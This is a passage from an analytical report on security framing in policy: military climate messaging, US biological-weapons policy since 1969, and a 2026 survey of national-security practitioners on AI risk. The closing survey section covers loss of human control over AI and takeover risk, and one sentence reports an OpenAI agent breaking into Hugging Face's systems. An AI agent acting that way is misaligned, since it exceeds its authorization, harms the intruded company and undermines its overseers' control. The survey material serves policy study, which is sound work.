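The most reasonable conclusion for someone choosing a speaker is that a military speaker can make a problem look like a military one. None of these results shows that a military speaker increased support for a climate policy. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, the most promising sign of increased support came when the speakers were Republican politicians.

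### What service members believe

Military messengers are only credible if people in the military hold these views. *Veterans are concerned about climate change and that matters*, published in The Conversation, describes a January 2019 survey by Motta and colleagues of 293 active-duty service members and veterans. The participants came from an opt-in online survey panel and resembled the veteran population in race, education and party. About 44% believed that humans are causing climate change, compared with 48% of Americans in a 2016 Pew survey that asked the same question. With 293 participants, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so there may be no difference between the two groups.

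Motta and colleagues also report that more than three-quarters of service members expected climate change to damage US bases, and that nearly two-thirds expected it to cause military conflict over food and water. These figures are too high for service members as a whole, because the researchers asked only participants who had already said that the Earth is warming. The published breakdown implies that these participants were roughly 78% of the sample. If we count everyone else as not expecting these effects, about 60% of the sample expected damage to bases and about half expected conflict, which is still a lot of concern for a group that leans conservative.

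The survey can't show whether military service caused the concern, because nobody randomly assigned people to serve. Experiencing a flood on a base may make people take climate change more seriously, but the more worried members of the panel might have felt the same if they had never enlisted. Among participants who thought the Earth was warming, 87% of those who blamed humans expected damage to bases, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Persuading the others that humans are responsible might not make them worry about bases, since a third factor, such as their politics, could explain both beliefs.

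The survey also provides little evidence about officers who make decisions. It combined veterans with people still in uniform, and a retired corporal and a serving colonel may see the issue differently. No one in the survey read a persuasive message, so we don't know what would have changed their minds.

### "Threat multiplier" in the Pentagon

Retired officers popularized the phrase "threat multiplier." According to the Wilson Center, the research organization CNA convened 11 retired three- and four-star generals and admirals in September 2006. After eight months of deliberation, they concluded that climate change seriously threatened American security, partly by making unstable regions more unstable. CNA asked what the nation should do about climate change, not just how the military should prepare, and the officers hoped to support President George W. Bush's call to confront it. They wanted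 action to start soon because delay would almost certainly make the risks worse.

Mogelgaard (2014), in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*, reports that CNA's board later used stronger language, calling climate change a "catalyst for conflict" in a follow-up report. That phrase describes a more direct danger than the older "threat multiplier," which the Department of Defense adopted that same year.

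Climate planning continued through the first Trump administration. Motta and colleagues note that the defense authorization act for 2018 required the department to identify the ten bases most at risk from climate change. A Republican-controlled Congress passed the act, and President Trump signed it. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, called climate change a challenge for the whole government. The work expanded greatly under President Joe Biden. WFAE's *Among the Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025) traces the increase to an order Biden signed in 2021, which stressed climate change as a national-security concern.

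By September 2024, the Department of Defense had committed itself in its *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024) to adaptation, such as protecting bases from storms, and to mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. It justified both by their military value. Flooded runways stop aircraft from flying, and vehicles that burn less fuel need fewer supply convoys in a war. But the plan's goals also included net-zero bases and vehicle fleets, as well as electricity without carbon pollution, which many Republicans would recognize from Biden's climate policy.

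Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, rejected the whole approach. He said in February that the department was "not in the business of climate change, solving the global thermostat", but of deterring and winning wars. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate and other subjects. According to Scientific American's *Pentagon Starts Purging Climate Change Measures*, several of them examined whether a hotter planet could make Africa less stable. The retired officers had called this kind of danger a threat multiplier.

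In a memo dated March 17, 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) called climate considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission" and ordered its branches to remove references to climate change from their mission statements. But Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning* reports that Hegseth made exceptions for protecting bases against extreme weather and for assessing how weather affects operations.

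That distinction causes practical problems. Will Rogers, a former climate adviser to the secretary of the Army, pointed out that the military designs its buildings to last 50 years. An engineer who plans a sea wall without climate projections has to guess how high the sea will be in 2075. *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* (Alexander, 2025) reported in October that Pentagon leaders had cut research and abandoned adaptation plans, which suggests that the exceptions protected less than they seemed to.

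### What the frame changed

The officers' argument could have led to lower emissions, better-protected bases or neither. The evidence is strongest for better-protected bases. After Hurricane Michael struck Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, the Air Force spent nearly $5 billion to repair it and prepare it for future storms. Andersen Air Force Base on Guam cost nearly $10 billion to repair and strengthen after a typhoon in 2023. For comparison, the department requested $5 billion for all its climate initiatives in its 2024 budget. Since any government would have repaired two important air bases, the security argument explains at most the spending on extra protection, which Alexander's figures don't separate from the cost of repairs.

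The department produced more plans than results on emissions. In 2022 it planned for all-electric tactical vehicles by 2050. The Army was developing a hybrid version of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle but had not deployed it by March 2025. The hybrid can travel further on the same fuel and switch to a battery to hide its heat from an enemy. A security argument can probably do most for the climate in cases like this, because an officer who doesn't care about emissions might still want the vehicle. The argument doesn't work for every source of carbon, because the military benefit of cutting emissions from, for example, an office building in Virginia is harder to see.

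The officers' larger hope was for national action on climate change. That depended on persuading Republicans, and there is little sign that this happened. When Hegseth cut the climate programs, senators objected on security grounds in a letter. The four senators named in the announcement from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Lawmakers to Hegseth* (2025), were all Democrats. Framing climate change as a security issue did not keep it from dividing the two parties, and Reuters' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies* presents it as one of many issues that do.

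The Pentagon's climate work survived Trump's first term but not the beginning of his second. Bret Strogen, who advised the Army on energy and sustainability during the first term, thinks the military should prepare for floods and drought but that reducing emissions is not its job. He and others were frustrated that the Biden administration had brought climate planning into programs never meant to cut emissions, which may have made those programs a target. If so, advocates lost some existing climate work by pushing for more.

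The change of leader alone may explain the reversal. Scientific American reports that Hegseth had long rejected climate science, and he might have cut a more modest program too. Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals overseen by the Heritage Foundation, had also grouped climate change with diversity programs as a political distraction from fighting wars. With only one reversal to study, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

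The security argument had its own weakness, because the defense secretary has a great deal of power to decide inside the department what affects the military's mission, whatever the evidence. Supporters said that climate change belonged in defense planning because it affected the mission, and Hegseth cut the programs by saying that it did not. An argument based on what the military owes the people living near its bases, for example, would at least not depend on how the secretary defines warfighting, though Hegseth could have rejected that too. Officials who want AI testing to outlast a supportive secretary face the same problem if their only argument is that it helps win wars.

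A law is harder to reverse than an executive order. Trump rescinded Biden's climate order almost immediately, whereas repealing a requirement in a defense act takes another act of Congress. Breaking Defense's *Ducking Climate Science Is a Danger to the U.S. Military* (2026), by a former senior climate adviser, appeals to Congress for this kind of help. But legislation is only a partial safeguard, because a determined secretary can still delay or neglect work that the law requires.

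### Deudney's objection

In a 1990 article, long before the CNA report, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that environmentalists should avoid the language of national security. He pointed out that military threats usually come from an enemy who means to do harm, while pollution is mostly an unintended result of ordinary economic activity, much of it domestic. Armed forces are built for organized violence, often under central command and in secret, whereas reducing pollution requires changes by companies and households outside military command. Deudney also doubted that environmental damage would often lead to war between countries, and he feared that appeals to nationalism would weaken the sense of shared interest needed to solve global problems.

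Deudney's argument applies better to emissions than to flooded bases. The Defense Department can raise a runway or move a fuel depot on its own, but it can't stop sea levels from rising. People who defend the military's climate work often rely on this narrower case. John Conger, a former Pentagon official, says that the work is about "missions and not emissions". Erin Sikorsky, who directs the Center for Climate and Security, warns about sending troops to places so hot that they and their equipment can't function. Commanders have to deal with heat even if Deudney is right about everything else. Alexander reports that the annual rate of heat exhaustion among service members rose by 52% between 2020 and 2024.

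However, the narrow case only supports adapting the military to a warmer world, while the retired officers of 2007 had wanted the country to limit the warming. An admiral can accept the whole argument about heat and flooding without having an opinion on emissions from power plants.

Motta and colleagues cite research that links shortages of food and water to armed conflict and violence against civilians, particularly in developing countries. This supports the idea that climate change is a threat multiplier without contradicting Deudney, whose doubts were about wars between states.

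His worry about nationalism looks more serious after 2025. Sherri Goodman, who was the Pentagon's top environmental official under President Clinton, called ignoring climate risks "a gift to China". Conger warned that Russia and China were expanding their presence in the melting Arctic. Both may well be right, and it makes sense to argue this way to a hawkish administration. But someone who worries about Chinese ships in the Arctic may ask for more American ships there, which would do nothing to slow the melting. They may also become less willing to negotiate about emissions with China, the largest emitter, without which no climate agreement can work well.

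### Migration as a threat

Climate-security messages often mention migration. Bolsen and colleagues' security appeal emphasized it, and American intelligence agencies listed refugee flows among the dangers of climate change in their 2019 threat assessment. Communicators usually mention migration to show that distant droughts will affect Americans, but readers may become more hostile to the people fleeing.

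Brown chose immigration as a theme because many Republicans care about it. In a 2019 survey she cites, 60% of Republicans ranked it among the three most important issues, and 63% agreed that immigrants were "invading the country and changing American culture". In her experiment, the border patrol agent's message about immigration produced the highest average concern about climate change, 5.35 out of 10, compared with 3.87 among people who read nothing. The three themes did not differ significantly overall, but Brown thought the immigration theme showed promise.

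The message about climate migration may show promise because readers already dislike immigration. If so, it could strengthen that dislike and lead readers to see a stronger border as the remedy. Brown asked participants which of ten climate policies they would support, but neither she nor Bolsen and colleagues asked about border policy or migrants themselves. A few more questions, such as how many refugees the country should admit, could have shown whether the extra concern about the climate came with more hostility to migrants.

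## Biological weapons: restraint in 1969, expansion after 1995

Security arguments have twice changed American policy on biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the country's germ weapons after advisers told him the United States didn't need them. From the mid-1990s, scientists and officials warned that terrorists could spread disease in American cities, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 the government spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefense. Presidents of both parties kept both policies, which made the policies more durable than the Pentagon's climate work.

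### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

By 1969 the American chemical and biological weapons program was in political trouble. An Army nerve-gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah the year before, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review, and the White House ordered one in May. Nixon reported the outcome in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), where he said that there had been no such review in over 15 years and that the programs lacked clear objectives.

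*A Farewell to Germs*, a 2002 history by biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, describes the debate inside the government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to attack with germs. According to Time's *Defense*, the Pentagon insisted that the United States had to match the Soviet Union's chemical and biological capability. Laird and the president's science advisers saw little use for germ weapons.

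Opponents of biological weapons argued that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. Biological weapons would add little, they said, because germs act slowly and commanders can't predict whom they will infect. The weapons were also cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction. A country that already has nuclear weapons has a lot to lose if that happens.

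In 1963, while advising the US arms control agency, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the Army's center for germ warfare. An officer there told him that biological weapons would save money. Meselson concluded that a cheap weapon of mass destruction was the last thing the United States should want to develop. He later helped collect thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition about chemical and biological weapons. He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and sent him papers during the review. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using such weapons, that circulated privately in September 1969. Meselson could therefore put public pressure on the White House while also advising it, which few campaigners can do.

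Tucker thought the government's public message was misleading. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, he pointed out that secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a massive scale. In his view, Nixon was trying to convince other countries that the weapons had little military use and weren't worth the effort. If he was right, American officials believed only that the weapons added little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and they worried that a country without any might conclude the opposite.

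Moral revulsion also played a part, and it strengthened the strategic argument, because a threat to retaliate with disease won't deter an enemy who doubts that an American president would carry it out. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In public, Nixon warned that germ weapons could cause uncontrollable epidemics.

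But revulsion can't fully explain the decision, because Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation and continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he ended official use of the term "chemical and biological warfare" so that officials would refer to the two programs separately. That made it easier to give up one without reopening the argument about the other.

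Tucker thought the Vietnam War was another likely factor. Nixon was under intense criticism for using herbicides, and giving up germ weapons let him announce a disarmament measure without hurting the war effort. The strategic argument may have succeeded partly because giving up the weapons was already politically convenient.

In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. American officials had been persuaded to show restraint, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The foreword to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) describes the secret Soviet program as the largest the world had ever seen.

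### Who raised the alarm

Western governments discovered the Soviet program between 1989 and 1992. In 1995 UN inspectors confirmed that Iraq had produced and stockpiled biological weapons. The same year, investigators learned that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had also tried to spread disease.

In November 1997, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television. According to *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009), he said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. In April 1998, a group of scientists met with President Bill Clinton, who had been alarmed by a thriller about a germ attack on New York, and warned him about biological weapons. In June 2001, several research centers ran an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former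 senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack.

That fall, someone mailed real anthrax to news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people became ill and five of them died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In January 2005, Senate majority leader Bill Frist told the World Economic Forum that the greatest existential threat in the world was biological and that an attack within ten years was "inevitable." He also called for a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project," according to *Bioweapons* in Issues in Science and Technology.

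### What the money bought

The warnings alone did not produce a boom in spending. Federal funding related to biological weapons was about $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001, which ended just before doctors identified the first victim of the letters, and nearly four times as high the next year. The table's funding figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) and an earlier analysis by the same center. Its laboratory counts come from GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) and include only laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, that were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

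| Year | Funding (billions of dollars) | Registered level-3 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | no count |
| 2002 | 5.0 | no count |
| 2003 | 5.6 | no count |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 415 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1,176 |
| 2008 | 6.5 (estimate) | 1,362 |

Most of the new money went to civilian biodefense. The Department of Health and Human Services received $324 million in 2001 and about $4 billion in 2003, largely for research, drugs and vaccines. Less than 2% of all funding through 2008 went to preventing other countries or groups from getting biological weapons. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts the total for civilian biodefense research since 2001 at about $79 billion and reports that Project BioShield had added 11 products to the national emergency stockpile.

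The number of registered laboratories more than tripled in four years, although some of that growth may come from how laboratories were registered and counted. New rules took effect in 2005, the year with the largest increase, and each institution decided whether a suite of rooms counted as one laboratory or several. The number of people with permission to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins rose by only about a quarter between 2004 and 2008. Still, much of the growth was real. State public health departments had 69 level-3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 in 2003. The number of working laboratories at level 4, the highest, rose from five to seven by June 2009, with more under construction.

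The security argument also led to regulation. In 2002 Congress required anyone who possessed certain dangerous germs or toxins to register with the government. The rules that followed included FBI background checks and unannounced inspections. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions for possible violations, and 13 of them had been fined a total of about $2 million. People who want government oversight of a dangerous technology can cite this as a case where fear of an attack produced binding rules. But a laboratory that had none of the listed germs or toxins didn't have to register.

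GAO also found that no federal agency was responsible for judging the total risk from all these laboratories. Each agency had built what it thought it needed, and nobody could say whether the country had too many. In its 2007 testimony, GAO had reported experts' view that every such laboratory carries some risk of human error, so the total risk would increase with the number of laboratories. It gave several examples of safety failures, including one at Texas A&M University, which did not report that workers had been exposed to dangerous germs. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that GAO still found oversight fragmented in 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC.

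Laboratory workers could also cause harm deliberately. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's biodefense institute had acted alone in carrying out the anthrax attacks that persuaded Congress to pay for more laboratories. He had died before he could face trial, so no court tested the evidence.

### Leitenberg's charge and the reply

Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, as saying that officials had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat for a decade. The Army War College published his analysis. In the foreword, the director of the college's research institute noted that Congress had provided almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no analysis of the threat.

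Leitenberg compared officials' claims with the evidence. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told senators in 2002 that Osama bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated biological weapons research program. A year later Tenet said that bin Laden had a sophisticated capability, although the documents Leitenberg obtained showed no sign that al-Qaeda had produced a weapon. British police announced they had found traces of the poison ricin in a London apartment, and a UN group later repeated the story, but laboratory tests had found none. Leitenberg also found that many government exercises assumed terrorists could make weapons far beyond the ability of any known group.

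He was concerned about what the money could have bought instead. The National Institutes of Health planned to spend $1.76 billion on biodefense research in 2006 and $120 million on influenza, which was killing about 36,000 Americans a year. In 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter protesting the agency's priorities.

Advocates of biodefense replied that a lack of past attacks was a poor guide to the future. A writer for Security Debrief said that Leitenberg's dismissal of "four guys in a cave" required rebuttal, and a Belfer Center analysis called it foolish to discount al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. Pita and Gunaratna report that an official commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological program was further along than American agencies had thought. The anthrax letters also proved that someone could produce a deadly powder. Leitenberg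 accepted that, but said nobody could draw conclusions about foreign terrorists from the letters until investigators knew who had sent them. The FBI's later allegation that a government scientist sent them strengthens his point. Advocates could answer that skills only government scientists had in 2001 may spread, a worry that AI has since revived.

Another reply is that much of the spending also helps against natural disease. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) separates programs that serve only biodefense from those with wider uses, and the wider programs receive most of the money. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson 2017) describes bipartisan support for work that covers natural epidemics and laboratory accidents as well as terrorism. One agency created for this work, the Biomedical Advanced Research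 and Development Authority, later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. That is a substantial benefit, but Leitenberg could fairly respond that a government worried about pandemics could have funded pandemic research directly, though it is unclear whether Congress would have paid as much for it.

Leitenberg seems right that officials exaggerated. Frist's ten years passed without a mass-casualty biological attack, but this is weak evidence because counterterrorism may have prevented one. Stronger evidence is that officials said more than their own documents supported. Leitenberg's claim that they exaggerated deliberately is harder to establish. When Vice President Dick Cheney repeated a disproved story about a ricin laboratory in Iraq, Leitenberg himself wrote that it had to be either ignorance or fabrication.

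### Did the warnings reach al-Qaeda?

More seriously, critics of the alarm claim that it gave terrorists the idea. Their evidence is a message dated April 15, 1999, and attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. It was on a computer that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. The writer said that he and his colleagues had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent worries that they were simple to make.

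This is better evidence than a public boast because he was writing privately to a colleague. But he was also trying to convince that colleague to start a program, and saying that the enemy feared these weapons helped his case. Tenet instead said that the 1995 Tokyo subway attack sparked al-Qaeda's interest. Both accounts could be true if the attack interested al-Qaeda's leaders in unconventional weapons generally and American warnings later drew their attention to biological weapons.

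Leitenberg believes that Zawahiri was referring to Cohen's television appearance. Pita and Gunaratna call this possible and mention a report that a photograph of Cohen with the bag of sugar was found in Afghanistan, but they cite Leitenberg's work for both points, so they don't independently confirm his view. The message doesn't name Cohen, and Zawahiri had also been reading books and journal articles about the weapons. The message is much better evidence that American warnings influenced him than that he was referring to Cohen.

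The program achieved very little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its organizers struggled to find qualified staff. All the public evidence suggests they never obtained a usable germ. The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 ended the work there. If the warnings did prompt the program, they may also have misled al-Qaeda by making a very difficult project sound easy.

American fears that the weapons were easy to produce caught the writer's attention, and this is the important detail for people who issue warnings. Cohen could have told the public that hospitals were unprepared for an epidemic without suggesting that a bag of powder could kill half of Washington. Officials don't always have that choice, because Congress may not fund defenses against an attack that sounds difficult to carry out. But some of the details that make a warning vivid to voters can also interest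 an attacker.

### Do defensive programs cause suspicion abroad?

Scientists who develop defenses against a disease often need to study how an enemy might use it. Nixon's 1969 order limited the US biological program to defense but allowed research into offensive uses of germs where it was necessary to design protection. Outside observers may struggle to tell such research from weapons development, so the security dilemma is particularly difficult here.

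Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work. His account suggests real suspicion, even after the United States had destroyed its stockpile. But it was convenient for people who built germ weapons to believe the enemy was building them too, and his account doesn't show whether the Soviet leadership would have stopped if it had trusted Nixon.

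Later projects gave other countries more reason to wonder about American intentions. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret research, described by officials as defensive, that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A few weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a proposed agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg warned that the expanded biodefense program could conflict with the convention and that nobody in the government was overseeing it adequately.

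Russia has since accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine. The accusations were false, but the United States had funded laboratories there to detect and control disease, and Russian officials used that fact to make the story more plausible. It is unclear whether they believed it. Showing that biodefense caused another country to arm would require records of that country's decisions. The largest known violation of the treaty began decades before the American expansion, so the expansion could not have prompted it. Biodefense plausibly feeds suspicion, but it has not been shown to have caused an arms race in germ weapons.

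### Mercy and war as ways of talking about disease

Politicians can also use humanitarian arguments to ask for money to fight disease. American policy on AIDS in Africa allows a rough comparison between these and security arguments. In 2000 the Clinton administration declared AIDS a threat to national security and sought about $254 million to fight it abroad. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years and called the plan "a work of mercy". Congress approved the program with votes from both parties.

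Jesse Helms, a hawkish Republican senator who had long opposed spending on AIDS, was one of the people who changed their minds in between. In 2002 he called for $500 million to prevent mothers from passing the virus to their children, citing conscience and Christian duty. This doesn't prove that mercy persuades better than security. Treatment had become much cheaper by 2003, Bush's party controlled Congress, and his administration also described AIDS as a security problem. But Helms is a counterexample to the idea that hawks only respond to threats. The appeal that worked on him also fit his religious beliefs, as advocates of moral reframing would expect.

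Experiments can separate the effect of wording from the effect of circumstances. In *The War on Prevention* (2015), David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz had people read about cancer either as an enemy to fight or in more neutral terms. Readers of the war version were less willing to limit behavior that raises cancer risk, such as drinking alcohol, and no more willing to take active steps against the disease. This is probably because people associate war with attacking, and cutting back doesn't feel like an attack. War language might weaken other appeals for restraint in the same way.

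During the COVID-19 pandemic, many leaders said their countries were at war with the virus. Francesca Panzeri, Simona Di Paola and Filippo Domaneschi tested this language on Italians in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021). They reported that its influence depended on readers' politics and sources of information, with some right-leaning readers more susceptible. A subgroup finding like this needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Calling a virus an enemy is milder than calling another country one, because a virus can't feel threatened and arm itself in response.

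Neither experiment compared a security argument with a humanitarian one. To make that comparison for health aid, a researcher would need to ask about several kinds of help. A message about outbreaks reaching American cities might increase support for containing Ebola abroad but not for treating malaria, which rarely spreads in the United States. The same message might also increase support for closing the border.

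### Useless weapons and an exposed country

The two episodes may have ended differently because the arguments implied different remedies. Nixon's advisers told him that a weapon was useless, so the government could simply stop funding it. Cohen and Frist said that the country was exposed, which no amount of spending can completely fix, since each new vaccine protects people against only one disease.

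This is only a hypothesis drawn from two cases, and the cases differed in other ways. Nixon's advisers were thinking about governments, which nuclear weapons could deter, while Clinton's and Bush's were worried about terrorists who might not care about retaliation. The United States had also suffered no germ attack by 1969. Spending jumped only after one in late 2001, which suggests that the attack mattered more than the argument. The money also created supporters, because universities, companies and state health departments all received some of it. The Army's germ-warfare program had far fewer defenders in 1969.

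The results also conflict less than they appear to. The United States never reversed Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, and his order explicitly allowed defensive research. An official could have agreed with the scientists of 1969 that the country shouldn't build these weapons and with the biodefense advocates of 2001 that it should protect itself from them. The laboratory rules of 2002 also complicate the hypothesis, since fear of exposure led to limits on Americans as well as to spending.

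An experiment with military officers could test the idea more directly. Researchers could describe the same fictional weapon to every officer, telling some that it adds nothing to the country's existing forces and others that an enemy could use it against American cities. Each officer would then say whether the United States should give up the weapon, build defenses against it or develop more of its own. If the idea is right, officers told that the weapon adds nothing should be more willing to give it up, and those told that an enemy could use it should be more willing to pay for defenses. The experiment would also show whether fear of the weapon makes officers want to have it, which we can't learn from either episode.

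## What American national-security practitioners believe about AI risk

The fullest public evidence of what American national-security practitioners believe about AI risk comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 current and former officials, officers and outside experts answered more than 70 questions. Most of them took loss of control over AI seriously, and many thought the government was unprepared for it.

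### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026. The survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 87% of the respondents had served in the US government, typically for ten years, and nearly half of those had worked at the Department of Defense. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, but the most common field of expertise was technology or technology policy (55%), compared with 35% for defense, weapons and command. The results therefore reflect the views of people who handle AI policy in and around the government more than those of commanders.

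IST found its respondents through professional networks and referrals, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has called for a ban on building superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it is safe. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but a skeptic could ask whether IST would have reached the same people with another sponsor.

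IST asked some questions only of people with the relevant expertise, but it didn't randomly vary the wording of any question or the order of the answers. The survey can therefore show what respondents believe, but not whether a security, ethics or science message would change their minds.

### Threats and loss of control

When asked for the top three threats that AI poses to American security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came second at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to those systems tied for third at 39% each.

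A separate question about military AI produced a different ranking. The leading concern, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI will speed up operations until commanders can't control them. This is also a loss of human control, but described in terms that officers use every day. The two questions offered different options, so we can't compare the percentages directly. Still, an advocate might do better with "the commander can no longer stop it" than with "humanity cedes its agency".

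Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% put the chance at 10% or higher. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Some of this spread may come from ambiguity in the question. The full report describes the scenario only as AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. Some respondents may have pictured a runaway program that engineers delete a week later, while others pictured a permanent takeover.

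IST's publicity overstates this result. The median probability respondents gave the scenario was 33%, so at least half of them thought it less likely than not. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead claims that 33% of respondents expected the scenario. Mauro's account of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

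If all 239 people who declined to take part had put the chance below 10%, including them would lower the share at or above that level from 87% to under 30%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how little we can infer from the survey about the wider security community.

Respondents were less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many therefore seem to think people could lose control of an AI system without a disaster on that scale. An advocate who convinces them that control might fail would still have to explain why the consequences would be so bad.

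The survey's most quoted figure is that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. Those who chose the same range for both could have put the risk slightly above or below their limit, so only 45% clearly put it above. Many others never named a limit, including the 24% who said they were too uncertain to choose one.

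Even so, at least 25 people with long experience of national security believe that their country is running a greater risk of catastrophe than it should accept, so warning them about the danger again would add little.

### Red lines

Respondents also chose which uses of AI should be off limits to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
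| AI may not autonomously control the systems that commanders use to direct nuclear forces | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The military would give up little by accepting the nuclear red lines. In the report's foreword, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, note that American policy already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions. People can also support these limits for purely practical reasons. Among the 42 respondents who answered further nuclear questions, the most feared outcome was an accidental war started by a false warning or a misread signal.

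Support was lower for the limits that look most like moral commitments. Domestic mass surveillance is unlikely to start a war, so the 52% who chose that red line were probably thinking of people's rights. Some respondents also objected to autonomous killing in itself. One wrote that there should be no fully autonomous lethal systems, calling this "a red line in and of itself". Another wanted to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, citing small drones already being used to hunt civilians in Ukraine.

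These answers contradict the idea that security professionals respond only to threats. More than half would accept limits on their own side's weapons and surveillance, an issue the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over in early 2026. But the survey included no question about their reasons. One officer might oppose autonomous killing because it is wrong, another because the software makes mistakes, and a third because enemies would copy it. An ethical argument would suit the first, while the second might prefer to see test results and the third to hear about proliferation.

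### Speed, safety and rivals

When asked whether AI development should prioritize speed or safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Shanahan and Reiner describe this as a tilt toward caution, though the gap between safety and speed is only about three people. The gap was wider among respondents with strong views, with 12% strongly prioritizing safety and 2% strongly prioritizing speed.

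Respondents were more cautious when asked more specific questions. Only 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build. 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed. (This result is separate from the 61% figure about catastrophe.) Most who chose "other" supported agreements conditionally, for example if there were a way to enforce them.

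Respondents nevertheless rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. About three-quarters thought testing models would work well, compared with 44% for coordination. They may think talks are worth trying but unlikely to succeed. For this audience, a proposal to test American models probably needs less defending than a treaty, partly because testing doesn't depend on China's cooperation.

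The respondents disagreed about whether to race or hold back. Some wrote about winning the competition with China, while others would move resources into arms control even if American AI became less capable. One respondent argued that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call those who insisted on American primacy a vocal minority but don't say how many there were.

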